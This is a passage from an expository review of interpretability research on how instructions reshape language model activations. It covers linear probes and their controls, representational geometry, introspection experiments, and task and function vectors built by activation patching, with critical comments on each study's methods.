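The tanh networks do contain separable subspaces, which an analysis of single units would miss. One plausible reason is that tanh is almost linear near 0. Rotating the activations of a linear layer, and adjusting the weights to match, doesn't change what the network computes, so training is unlikely to align a function with individual units. The score of 0.28 for motion and colour is large for these networks. They were about 87% accurate, so reducing one task to guessing without affecting the other would give an index of only 0.37.

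(In the softplus network, the general linear map scored slightly below the rotation. Every rotation is also a linear map, so the best linear map can't be worse. The search must have missed it, and small differences in the table mean little.)

A flexible enough search might find separate subspaces in any network. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility on the motion and colour networks. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. The search also failed to separate tasks that overlapped. It could not separate choosing the stronger of two stimuli from making the same choice after a delay, or from making it while ignoring a second sense, and the index never exceeded about 0.05. This would be expected if related tasks share components, and it limits the claim in the paper's title to tasks that have little in common.

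Saha and colleagues also removed single directions from the motion and colour networks. For each variable, they found the direction that best predicted it. These directions accounted for about 77% of the variance in motion strength, 76% for colour, and over 99.9% for the cue. Yet removing any one of them changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network receives the cue again at every time step, so the cue can still act on the other directions after the one that best predicts it is removed.

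## Reading the task from a language model's activations with probes

The information researchers can read from a language model's activations can differ from the information the model uses, as it did in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues. A language model also receives its task as words, so a probe that seems to detect the task may only be detecting one of those words.

To train a linear probe, researchers run the model on many prompts, record the activation vector h at a chosen layer and token, and label each vector with the property they want to read. They then search for weights w and a constant b that make

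p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The language model's own weights stay fixed. The probe's score is its accuracy on prompts outside the training set, and repeating the procedure at every layer shows where in the model the property becomes readable.

A probe can be trained to predict the task, such as whether the prompt asks for a number, from traces of the instruction in the activations. It can also be trained to predict the correct answer to the task, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, which is a property of the content. Comparing the answer probe's scores under different prompts tests whether the instruction made that property easier to decode from the activations.

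### A probe that detects a word

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish requests for a number from yes-or-no questions. The training prompts all read "How many … are in this photo?" or "Are there … in this photo?", with different objects filled in. Suppose also that one entry of the activation vector, m, is 1 if the prompt contains the word "many" and 0 otherwise. A probe that predicts "number" whenever m is above 0.5 is right about every prompt of these two forms, including prompts about new objects. It fails on other wordings:

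| Prompt | Required answer | m | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cars are in this photo? | number | 1 | number |
| Are there cars in this photo? | yes or no | 0 | yes or no |
| Count the cars in this photo. | number | 0 | yes or no |
| Are there many cars in this photo? | yes or no | 1 | number |

The last two rows show why the test set needs *held-out wordings*, meaning ways of phrasing the task that never occur in the training set. Holding out individual prompts isn't enough, because the same wording then appears in both sets.

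Another control is a classifier that gets only the list of words in each prompt. In this example, it would match the probe on the original wordings, so the probe's perfect score would not be evidence that the model had computed anything from the instruction. The model's input embeddings provide much the same baseline. If they are averaged over the prompt, a linear probe can learn only how often each token occurs, apart from any information about position.

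Shuffled labels guard against a different error, a probe that is too flexible. With 4,096 numbers per activation vector and 2,000 training prompts, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so high training accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode the task. After shuffling, accuracy on new prompts should fall to chance. A stricter version gives each wording a random label and keeps that label wherever the wording occurs. If a probe can predict these labels on new prompts, it must be recognising individual wordings.

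Shuffling the labels prompt by prompt would not reveal that the probe relies on the word "many". Random labels are unrelated to the word, so accuracy would drop to chance, making the perfect score on the real labels look even more impressive.

### Do relevant prompts make the answer easier to read?

Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, used probes to test whether a model represents the answer to a question, such as "Is this a toxic comment?", more clearly when the question comes before the text. They used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019, and wrote five prompts for each of four kinds of task: detecting toxicity, judging sentiment, identifying a topic, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they also ran the models on the texts alone and on texts preceded by random words. They averaged the activations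 over all tokens and trained a new probe for each prompt.

These are some of the scores for the last layer. The score for toxic comments is F1, which combines the share of toxic comments that the probe finds with the share of flagged comments that are toxic. The score for film reviews is the accuracy in telling positive reviews from negative ones.

| Texts | Model | No prompt | Random words | Toxicity prompts | Sentiment prompts |
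|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | BERT | 60.65 | 61.11 | 61.55 | 61.57 |
| Toxic comments | RoBERTa | 61.17 | 61.87 | 61.68 | 61.24 |
| Toxic comments | GPT-2 | 60.25 | 59.28 | 59.63 | 59.64 |
| Film reviews | BERT | 86.90 | 87.07 | 87.05 | 87.28 |
| Film reviews | RoBERTa | 90.73 | 90.51 | 90.17 | 90.48 |

The toxicity prompts raised BERT's score on toxic comments by 0.9 points, but the sentiment prompts did just as well, and random words achieved half of the gain. With GPT-2, every kind of prompt lowered the score. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy conclude that prompts do change how readable the answers are, but not in a way that consistently depends on their relevance. (The tests on whether one sentence follows from another add little. On one of these datasets, which has two about equally common answers, accuracy was between 47% and 51% with every prompt, so the probes could not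 read the answer at all.)

They also tried an artificial prompt effect, in which they computed one vector for the comment and another for the instruction, separately, and averaged the two. This moves every comment by the same amount, and at each of the two layers they tested, the probe scores stayed within 0.03 points of each other. The reason is that a new probe can absorb an additive shift s into its constant:

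w·(h + s) + b = w·h + (b + w·s)

The same argument applies to multiplicative gating. If a prompt multiplies one feature by 0.1, a new probe can multiply the corresponding weight by 10 and make the same predictions. More generally, no invertible affine map changes the accuracy of the best possible linear probe, although a heavily shrunken feature is harder to find with limited data. Similar scores therefore mean that the prompt left the answer about as readable as before, but it may still have moved the representations a long way and changed the distances between them.

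Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy acknowledge that their models may have had too little training to benefit from prompts, and that the results may not carry over to larger models trained to follow instructions. Their averaging over tokens may also have hidden an effect. The film reviews have a mean length of 233 words and most of the prompts have about ten or fewer, so the average mainly reflects the review.

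### The text's tokens and the output tokens

Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, used newer models and probed different tokens separately. Their main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama-3.1, OLMo-2 and Qwen-2.5 families. The models answered "yes" or "no" to one of five questions about a text: whether it is grammatical, whether it contains a stereotype, whether its reasoning is consistent, whether it is plausible given common knowledge, and whether its last sentence fits the story before it. Each task had 5,000 texts. One set of probes predicted the correct answer from activations averaged over the text's tokens, and another predicted it from activations at the output tokens.

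One version of the prompt put the instruction before the text, another put it after the text, and a third gave four solved examples and no instruction. When the instruction comes after the text, the text's activations can't depend on it, so this version shows what the model computes about the text without the instruction. Probe accuracy differed between the three versions by at most 0.7 points at the text's tokens and 2.2 points at the output tokens.

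A model's activations thus contain about as much readable information on whether a sentence is grammatical whether or not the model has been asked about grammar yet. This resembles the late selection described for the photograph at the start. It also fits the results of Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, who averaged mostly over the text's tokens.

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it only from the text's tokens lowered the models' accuracy by 4.0 points and probe accuracy at those tokens by 0.8. Blocking it from all tokens after the instruction lowered the models' accuracy by 58 points, but lowered probe accuracy by only 0.8 points at the text's tokens and 3.0 at the output tokens.

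The 58-point drop is less informative than it looks. The models averaged 66% with the instruction first, so they fell to about 8%, far below the 50% expected from choosing "yes" or "no" at random, so most replies were probably neither word. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that losing the instruction about the form of the answer may account for part of the drop.

The results behind the 4.0-point average also differ between tasks. When the text's tokens could not attend to the instruction, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar but rose by 6 on the stories. For grammar, probe accuracy at the text's tokens fell by at most about 2 points. The instruction must therefore have changed something at those tokens that affects the model's answer but that a grammaticality probe doesn't measure. This makes the paper's title too strong, at least for this task.

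Another test replaced the instruction with an unrelated question about whether the text contains the letter "a" a given number of times. Probe accuracy for the original answer then fell by 10 points at the output tokens and by 2 points at the text's tokens.

*Instruction tuning*, which is further training on following instructions, had a similarly uneven effect. It substantially raised probe accuracy at the output tokens but left it nearly unchanged at the text's tokens, apart from a slight increase in the upper layers. Waldis and colleagues link this to the hypothesis that such training mainly changes how a model expresses what it already encodes. The probes' measure of information also rose more with model size at the output tokens (46% from the smallest to the largest Qwen-2.5 model) than at the text's tokens (30%).

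However, the probes at the output tokens may partly be detecting the answer word. The model outputs a single "yes" or "no". If the recorded activations belong to that word's own token, they start from the vector for "yes" or "no", and a probe can learn which answer the model gave. The probe would then score higher whenever the model does, which would help explain why probe accuracy at the output tokens tracked the models' accuracy so closely (a rank correlation of 0.62, compared with −0.15 at the text's tokens). Waldis and colleagues report that these probes agreed most with the models' answers in the early layers. This fits the explanation, because a token before the answer would be unlikely to carry much information about the text in those layers. The finding that the text's tokens stay stable doesn't depend on this issue.

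### Telling a model to think about something else

An instruction can also be about something unrelated to the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude models with a prompt to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". A second version of the prompt was to write the sentence without thinking about the word.

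Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between a *concept vector* for the word and the model's activations at each token of the written sentence. The concept vector is the model's activations just before it responds to a request to talk about the concept, minus the average for many other words. This works like a probe with fixed weights. Those weights don't come from the "think" and "don't think" prompts, so they can't be fitted to the wording of those prompts.

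In all the models, the concept was stronger under "think" than under "don't think". In most models, it was still stronger than unrelated words under "don't think". The gap typically appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank toward the end. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as the direct instruction.

Both versions contain the word "aquariums", so that word alone can't explain the gap, but the word "don't" could. To test this, Lindsey tried prompts such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums", followed by the request to write the sentence. The gap was much smaller or absent, which suggests that the models respond to the instruction and not merely to a negative word near the concept.

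In an earlier experiment, from 2025, Ji-An and colleagues chose the direction in advance. As Lindsey describes it, the prompt contained examples with labels that depended on how far the model's activations pointed along that direction. From these examples, models learned to report the value for new inputs and to shift their own activations along the direction. Lindsey objects that the prompt also called for output similar in meaning to the positive examples, so the shift may have been a by-product of preparing that output. The aquarium experiment has a similar weakness, although there the model is explicitly told that it need not write anything about the word.

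Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, extended this work to newer Claude models with a different way of reading activations. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated a direction from the average effect of a small change in a layer's activations on the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later. Comparing an activation vector with these directions gives a ranking of tokens.

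In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top-ranked words included "arithmetic" in earlier layers, then "nine", and then "seven". Neither number is in the instruction, so the model had to compute them rather than copy them from the prompt. Across many such trials, the target concept almost never reached the top of the ranking without an instruction, but often did when the model was told to focus on it. When the model was told to ignore the concept, the rate was in between.

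Gurnee and colleagues also report that merely mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. This need not contradict Lindsey's controls, which compared a positive mention with a negative one. If both activate the concept about equally, the gap between them will be small. But the finding does mean that a high reading under "think about aquariums" isn't, on its own, evidence of control. The difference between the readings under "think" and "don't think" is better evidence.

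Their experiments also show that an instruction can change the readings at identical text. The same passage followed one of two questions, one asking for the next word and the other asking for its part of speech. The word "adjective" ranked highly at three tokens of the passage after the second question and at none after the first. The model still continued with an adjective after the first question, so it must have represented the part of speech in some form both times. The question changed whether the part of speech was also present in a form close to the word that names it. This need not conflict with the findings of Waldis and colleagues, because a probe trained separately for each question might find the part of speech equally readable.

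Both of these studies of instructed control come from Anthropic. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, followed up a different experiment by Lindsey. They tested whether three families of open models can detect a concept that researchers add to their activations. Neither that work nor the criticism that such detection may only be a general response to anomalies addresses whether a model can change its activations when told to.

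### Readable information that the model may not use

A low probe score doesn't prove that information is absent, because a linear probe finds only what a weighted sum can extract. Waldis and colleagues tested whether this limit affected their results by adding one or two hidden layers to their probes, which made little difference.

A model may not use information that a probe can read accurately from its activations. When Waldis and colleagues told the models to swap "yes" and "no" in their answers, accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points. Probes could still read the correct judgment almost as well as before, so the models had the information but failed to apply it as instructed.

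The "aquariums" reading is an even simpler case. In Claude Opus 4.1, it fades to the level of unrelated words by the final layer, and Lindsey concludes that it has effectively no influence on the output. A probe in the middle layers would still detect it. (Later tokens could in principle pick it up through attention, which a reading at the current token can't rule out.)

Gurnee and colleagues more directly compared what is present in a model's activations with what the model uses. They split each concept vector into a small part made from a few of their word directions, which accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of an item in some category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped one of the two parts for that of a different item. Swapping the small part put the new item among the model's five most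 likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size.

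## Measuring the shape of the change between two instructions

The distances between inputs' activation vectors can reveal changes that don't affect probe accuracy. Researchers run many inputs with one prompt and record the distance between every pair of activation vectors in a *representational dissimilarity matrix*. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014) describes it as a symmetric table with the inputs along both sides and zeros on the diagonal. A thousand photographs give 499,500 different pairs.

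Researchers compare two prompts by correlating the entries of the prompts' tables, a method that comes from neuroscience. *Representational geometry* (2013) explains that with this method, researchers don't need to work out which unit of a network corresponds to which neuron.

Some changes leave the pattern of distances as it was. Suppose a new prompt turns every activation vector x into b + c·xQ, where b is a fixed vector, c is a positive number, and Q is a rotation or reflection. The distance between inputs x and y becomes

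|(b + c·xQ) − (b + c·yQ)| = c·|(x − y)Q| = c·|x − y|

The shift b cancels, and Q doesn't change the length of any vector. Every distance grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the closest pair is still the closest pair. Scaling only some dimensions is different. Three photographs at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4) are 3, 4 and 5 apart. If the first coordinate doubles, the distance of 3 becomes 6 while the distance of 4 stays the same, so a different pair is now closest. (All this assumes ordinary straight-line distance. Cosine similarity depends on angles from the origin, which a shift can change.)

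Researchers can also build a target table from the correct answers. For "How many people are in this image?", the target distance between two photographs is the difference in the number of people they show. If the model's table correlates better with this target under the counting question than under another question, the counting question has reorganised the model's representations of the photographs around the task.

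### Six models and six datasets

Cheng and Kriegeskorte made this comparison in three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). Each dataset came with questions about two different properties:

| Inputs | Number | Prompt A asks about | Prompt B asks about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 1,920 | topic | emotion |
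| Short passages | 1,440 | topic | writing style |
| Sentences containing numbers | 1,247 | numbers mentioned | kind of numerical task |
| Emotional images | 1,600 | content | emotion evoked |
| Pictures in several artistic styles | 1,920 | scene | style |
| Everyday photographs | 1,000 | presence of people | number of people |

They also tried yes-or-no questions about a single value, such as "Does this text express joy?", and irrelevant questions such as "What is the capital of France?".

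To measure the size of the change, they divided the squared distance between the activations under the two prompts by the squared length of the activations under prompt A. This ratio was between 0.0001 and 0.01 in early layers and between 0.1 and 1 in the top layers. A ratio of 0.01 means the change was about a tenth as long as the original vector. Switching from an irrelevant question to a relevant one caused the largest changes, and switching between two yes-or-no questions about the same property caused the smallest.

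The distances between inputs also correlated increasingly with the target for prompt B as depth increased, and in the top layers the correlation was clearly higher when the model had received prompt B. Inputs with the same label also formed tighter clusters, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte measured with the *silhouette score*. If a photograph is on average 2 away from others with its label and 5 away from the nearest other group, its score is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6.

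### Five maps from one prompt to the other

Next, they looked for the simplest map that turns the activations under prompt A into those under prompt B. Let x be an input's activation vector under prompt A, and let μA and μB be the averages over all inputs under the two prompts. The five maps, from least to most flexible, are

shift: x + (μB − μA)

rotation with uniform scaling: μB + c(x − μA)Q

rotation with axis-wise scaling: μB + (x − μA)QD

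affine: μB + (x − μA)M

nonlinear: μB + g(x − μA)

Q is again a rotation or reflection, and c is a single scaling factor. D is a diagonal matrix that scales each axis by its own factor after the rotation. M can be any matrix, so it can mix dimensions, and g is a small neural network. Each map has to be the same for all inputs. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted the maps on four fifths of the inputs and tested them on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set.

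The share of variance a map explains is

R² = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error with no map)

and its own contribution is its R² minus that of the map before it. If the squared error is 100 with no map, 40 with the shift and 30 with rotation and uniform scaling, the shift contributes 60% and the rotation 10%.

The shift contributed the most for every type of prompt pair. The affine map came next, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. The shift was most dominant in the early layers, and the other maps contributed most in the final ones. The shift contributed less in the early layers of OPT-2.7B than in those of the other two language models, and more in the late layers of BLIP-2 than in those of the other two image models.

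The small contribution of the nonlinear map is weak evidence that the change is linear. The network g had only 512 hidden units, whereas an activation vector in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 entries, so g couldn't even reproduce every affine map. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe its contribution as a lower bound.

The maps did not depend much on wording. In Llama-3-8B, maps fitted to paraphrases of the emotion question predicted the activations for the original question almost as well as maps fitted to that question, except in the earliest layers. In LLaVA-OneVision, this was mainly true of deeper layers. The maps transferred less reliably to other material. When Llama's maps for the stories were applied to the passages in different writing styles, the shift explained much less in the deeper layers. Part of the "task" shift must therefore depend on what the inputs are about.

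### Replacing the activations at one layer

A map that predicts the activations well might still miss the part that matters for the answer. To test this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran held-out inputs with prompt A, replaced the last prompt token's activations at one layer with the mapped ones, and let the model continue. As a ceiling, they inserted the activations recorded under prompt B itself. These are some of the answers from LLaVA-OneVision, with the replacement at layer 22 of 28 and counting as the target task:

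| Question in the prompt | Photograph | No replacement | Shift | Rotation (either scaling) | Affine | Activations from prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there people? | 1 | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Are there people? | 2 | yes | five | five | five | five |
| Are there people? | 3 | yes | two | two | 10 | 10 |
| Capital of France? | 1 | Paris | two | zero | 0 | 0 |
| Capital of France? | 2 | Paris | two | five | five | five |
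| Capital of France? | 3 | Paris | two | two | two | 10 |

Adding one fixed vector changed the answer from "yes" to "five". The vector is the same for all photographs, so it can't contain the number. Either the activations under the first question already contained the number, or later layers obtained it from the image.

With the question about France, the shift produced a number, but it was the same for all three photographs. The rotation did better, and it differs from the shift only in what it does to each photograph's deviation from the average. Those deviations must therefore have contained information about the number of people even when the question was about France.

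Across all the models and datasets, the shift steered behaviour substantially, and each more flexible map brought the answers closer to those for prompt B. But the effect of the shift varied between models. With the shift, Qwen3-VL usually still answered "yes, there are people in this image", while with the affine map it gave a count.

The results for geometry were different. A shift or a rotation with uniform scaling can't improve the match with the target distances, because neither changes the ranking of distances between representations. Axis-wise scaling improved the match somewhat. The affine map was the first to come close to the geometry under prompt B, and the nonlinear map added a smaller gain.

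The map that explained the most variance did nothing to reorganise the inputs, yet it changed many answers. Distances alone therefore can't predict behaviour, because a shift or rotation that preserves them can still change what the next layer computes.

### What the maps say about adding and multiplying

These results only partly fit an additive account. We would expect the large shift if attention heads added a similar task vector for every input. But a fixed vector can't explain the changed distances between representations at the layer where it is added, so some of the change must depend on the input. Gates in earlier layers or the heads themselves could have produced that part.

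As a test for multiplicative gating, axis-wise scaling can misclassify even a perfect gate, because it first finds the rotation that best aligns the two sets of activations and only then scales each axis. Cheng and Kriegeskorte describe it as isolating gain changes along each axis, but these are axes of the rotated space, not single units.

For example, suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 across inputs and a correlation of 0.8. The task only multiplies the second unit's activity by 0.1. If both units average 0 before the change, the best-fitting rotation is about 33 degrees, although nothing has rotated. The procedure then attributes 82% of the change to rotation with uniform scaling, 10% to axis-wise scaling and 8% to the affine map. If the second unit averages 5 instead, the multiplication also lowers that average to 0.5, and this shift in the mean accounts for 96% of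 the change.

The shares of variance therefore can't determine whether the task acted by adding or by multiplying.

The success of the affine map shows that the number of people was linearly readable under both questions. This fits the finding of Waldis and colleagues that a judgment can be readable whether or not the instruction asks for it. The map can work like a set of linear probes, reading the number from its location under one question and writing it to its location under the other. The model can't be applying the map itself, because it never has the activations for prompt A when it processes prompt B.

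The experiments also cover a narrow range of conditions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced one token's activations at one layer, so later layers could still attend to the original question. They tested only instructions without worked examples.

### Examples, instructions and soft prompts

In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared three ways to specify a task: an instruction that lists the possible categories, up to 40 worked examples, and a *soft prompt*, a short series of trained vectors placed before the input. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning. Another language model wrote the 1,000 sentences in the main dataset. Each sentence has a sentiment, a topic and an intent, and each of these three attributes has five possible categories.

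Their main measure was *manifold capacity*, which reflects how easily a linear boundary can separate the categories. It is based on projecting the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions. If D* is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a boundary can still separate a category from the rest, and P is the number of categories, then

capacity = P / D*

With five categories, the capacity is 0.5 if separation takes 10 dimensions and 1 if it takes 5.

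A pure shift preserves the ranking of distances but can change capacity, because the boundary has to pass through the origin. Two categories at 1 and 3 on a line are on the same side of 0, but shifting them by −2 puts them at −1 and 1, on opposite sides. Higher capacity alone therefore doesn't prove that the distances changed. In these experiments, though, the categories often also came to occupy fewer dimensions, which a shift would not cause.

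The instruction had little effect on the tokens of the sentence itself and acted mainly at the last token, where it raised capacity from about layer 8 onward. Worked examples raised capacity in both places. At the sentence's tokens, the increase was nearly the same whether the examples had correct labels, arbitrary letters or consistently swapped labels, so it apparently came from seeing similar sentences. Examples for one task even made the categories of the other two tasks easier to separate in the middle layers. At the last token, the effect reversed in the late layers, where more examples for one task lowered the capacity for the others.

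Soft prompts had no such effect in the early layers. In later layers, they reduced the separability of the irrelevant categories more sharply than examples did.

The most separable representations did not give the best answers. Even a few examples gave higher capacity at the last token than the instruction did, but lower accuracy. Soft prompts gave higher accuracy than examples despite lower capacity. With five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the researchers picked, while capacity barely changed.

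Kirsanov and colleagues attribute this to *readout alignment*, how well the directions that separate the categories match those that the model's output layer uses to choose a word. This is plausible, and it would also explain why a rotation can improve behaviour without changing any distances. But their scoring counted any word outside the list of categories as an error. Accuracy below 10% is worse than guessing among five categories, so in the worst runs the model may often have failed to recognise what form the answer should take. Kirsanov and colleagues did not measure the alignment directly, and they recommend doing so by comparing the output layer with separately trained classifiers.

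### Straighter paths through a text

A prompt also has a shape along its length, since each token adds another point to a path through activation space. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how sharply this path turns in Gemma-2-27B. If x(k) is the residual stream at token k, then

v(k) = x(k + 1) − x(k)

curvature at k = angle between v(k) and v(k + 1)

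straightening = average curvature in the first layer − average curvature in a later layer

Shifting, rotating or uniformly scaling the whole path changes neither these angles nor the ranking of distances. The measure is based on the idea that a model can predict the next step more easily when the path is straight.

In one task, the researchers placed 36 common words on a 6 × 6 grid and gave the model the words visited on a random walk. As the walk got longer, the model gave higher scores to words that were neighbours on the grid, and the path in the middle layers became straighter. Straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the neighbours' scores and 0.87 with the gap between the scores of neighbours and other words. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because each was calculated from averages at only five context lengths, and any two quantities that grow with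 context would correlate strongly.

In a harder version, each grid position stood for four related words, and the walk showed one of them at random. The researchers made sure that certain pairs of words from neighbouring positions never appeared next to each other in the context. The model still predicted these transitions, and its path still became straighter, so memory for particular word pairs can't explain the effect.

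When the prompt contained worked examples, straightening did not correspond to solving the task. When the model had to name a country's capital, adding examples made the path straighter over the tokens that introduced each answer, but not over the answers themselves. In a set of riddles, the path over the answers was less straight with eight examples than with one. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different mechanisms for different kinds of context. But their analysis of the capitals task included only correct answers, so it shows how straightness changed with the number of examples, not whether it differed between correct and incorrect answers. They also did not intervene on the activations, and they studied only one family of models.

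### Inferring a rule that nobody states

In all but the grid tasks, the prompt stated the task or demonstrated it with examples. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) studied a task in which the model has to infer the current rule from feedback. Each of four nonsense words has a correct response, "left" or "right", that earns $5 or $25. At unannounced points, the correct responses to all four words reverse. A model that has inferred the rule needs only one unexpected outcome to change its responses to all four words, including those it hasn't seen since the reversal.

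The researchers counted a session as showing inference if the model responded better than chance to the first new word after that surprise. Only 16.2% of sessions with the untrained open-weight models met this standard.

Zeng and Wang trained a linear probe to identify the current rule from the activations for two of the words, then tested it on the other two. Its accuracy was 75% in sessions without inference and 85% in sessions with it. They also computed the *parallelism score*, which is the average cosine similarity between the directions in which a change of rule moves different words' representations. The score was 0.41 without inference and 0.50 with it. Both differences were largest in the higher layers. Probes could identify the word itself almost perfectly in either kind of session.

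If a change of rule shifted every word's representation by the same vector, the parallelism score would be 1. The rule would then be easy to read from any word's representation, but a later nonlinear step would still have to combine the rule with the word to choose a response, as in the small mathematical examples.

The geometric difference between sessions may partly be due to model size. The researchers pooled sessions from models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and inference was much more common in the larger ones (a correlation of 0.83 with the logarithm of size). Larger models also tended to encode the rule more clearly.

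Zeng and Wang also tried to change the geometry by training. Training on sequences from the same kind of task, with new nonsense words, raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1% and the average parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64. In a second experiment, they trained the models only to make the directions for rule, response and reward more parallel, not to predict text. This raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2% to 43.2%. Training only the higher layers in this way raised accuracy on the first new word by about 21 percentage points, while training only the lower layers gave no reliable improvement.

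This is better evidence that geometry plays a causal role than the comparison between sessions, but it does not isolate the effect of geometry. To compute the directions, the training procedure groups trials by the true rule and the correct response, at a token before the response appears. Training therefore gave the models information about the right answers as well as pushing them toward parallel directions, and either could have improved their inference.

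## Inserting a task representation into another run

Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced a model's activations with those recorded under a different question about the same photograph, so the inserted activations could contain the answer as well as the task. Taking the activations from a prompt about something else separates the task from the answer. If activations from a prompt about Peru make a model name the capital of Spain, they must have supplied the task of naming a capital, because they can't have supplied the word "Madrid".

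Both experiments use activation patching, which copies activations from a source prompt into the matching layer and token of a target prompt. Researchers can overwrite only the output of one attention head, or the whole residual stream at a token, which discards everything the earlier layers added. Because any large disturbance may change an answer, they can insert activations from an unrelated source as a control.

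If the model doesn't switch to the source task, the reason can be hard to identify. The patched activations may not encode the task, later layers may not use the task information at that token, or the rest of the target prompt may outweigh the patch.

### Replacing one hidden state

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts that contained worked examples and no instruction. For naming capitals, a source prompt might be

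France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →

The *task vector* is the residual stream at the last arrow after some middle layer L. Peru is a dummy query. The arrow attends to whatever precedes it, so the vector will contain something about the query, and using a country that never appears in the test keeps the answer out of it. (Blocking the arrow's attention to the query worked poorly.)

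The target prompt is only "Spain →". The model processes it up to layer L, the researchers overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the task vector, and the later layers finish the computation. The overwrite erases any information from "Spain" that had already reached the arrow, so attention heads in the later layers have to retrieve it again, using queries computed from the inserted vector.

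Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks with one-token answers on seven models, choosing L for each model on separate data. When LLaMA 13B had to name capitals, it was right 17% of the time without examples, 84% with the task vector, and 86% with the examples in the prompt. Across tasks, the vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that examples gave, but it preserved less on some tasks. When Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish, accuracy was 76% with examples and 26% with the vector.

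They also inserted a task vector into prompts that contained examples of a different task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, the model followed the inserted vector 77% and 78% of the time. The state at the last token therefore largely determined the task, even though later layers could still attend to the conflicting examples.

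Hendel and colleagues examined which words a task vector favours by converting it into a score for every word in the vocabulary, as the model's output layer does. For the capitals task in LLaMA 13B, the twenty highest-scoring words included "capital" and "cities", which were not in the prompt. In Pythia 12B, the same conversion gave mostly single letters, but the vector still raised accuracy on the capitals task from 19% to 58%.

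### Adding the average output of a few heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that carry information about the task to the last token. They considered only attention heads, because only heads move information between tokens. For capitals, the method works as follows.

They run the model on many correct prompts and average each head's output at the last token. They then shuffle the answers, as in "France → Cairo, Japan → Paris, Egypt → Tokyo, Spain →", which makes the model less likely to answer "Madrid". In this run, they replace one head's output at the last token with its average from the correct prompts, and calculate

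effect of the head = P("Madrid") with the replacement − P("Madrid") without it

If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. They repeat this for every head and average the effects over many prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they keep the ten with the largest average effect. The *function vector* for capitals is the sum of these heads' average outputs on the capitals prompts. For another task, they use the same ten heads but average their outputs over that task's prompts.

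Shuffling is a better baseline than removing the examples. The shuffled prompt still shows that the answer should be a city, so a head that carries only that information will have little effect.

Finally, they add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, including capitals:

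| Model | Prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model could answer with ten correct examples, so the vector restored 57.5% of the model's existing ability. Their scores are not directly comparable with those of Hendel and colleagues. When Todd and colleagues added GPT-J's average hidden state instead of the function vector, accuracy without examples was 9.5%.

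The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When the vector for opposites was inserted after a phrase such as "The word 'x', means", GPT-J produced the opposite of x 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5% without it.

Adding a function vector to a layer shifts that layer's activations in the same way whether the prompt names Spain or Japan. The answers differ, so later layers must combine the vector with the country. In line with this, the effect dropped sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers. If the vector worked simply by raising the scores of certain words, adding it late should have worked about as well.

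Later work has built function vectors from written instructions and extended the method to models that accept images. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) used relations such as "above" and "left of" as the tasks. They report that the vectors improved accuracy without examples, but the models were poor at the task to begin with. Even with four examples, Qwen3-VL was right only 26.8% of the time on artificial scenes.

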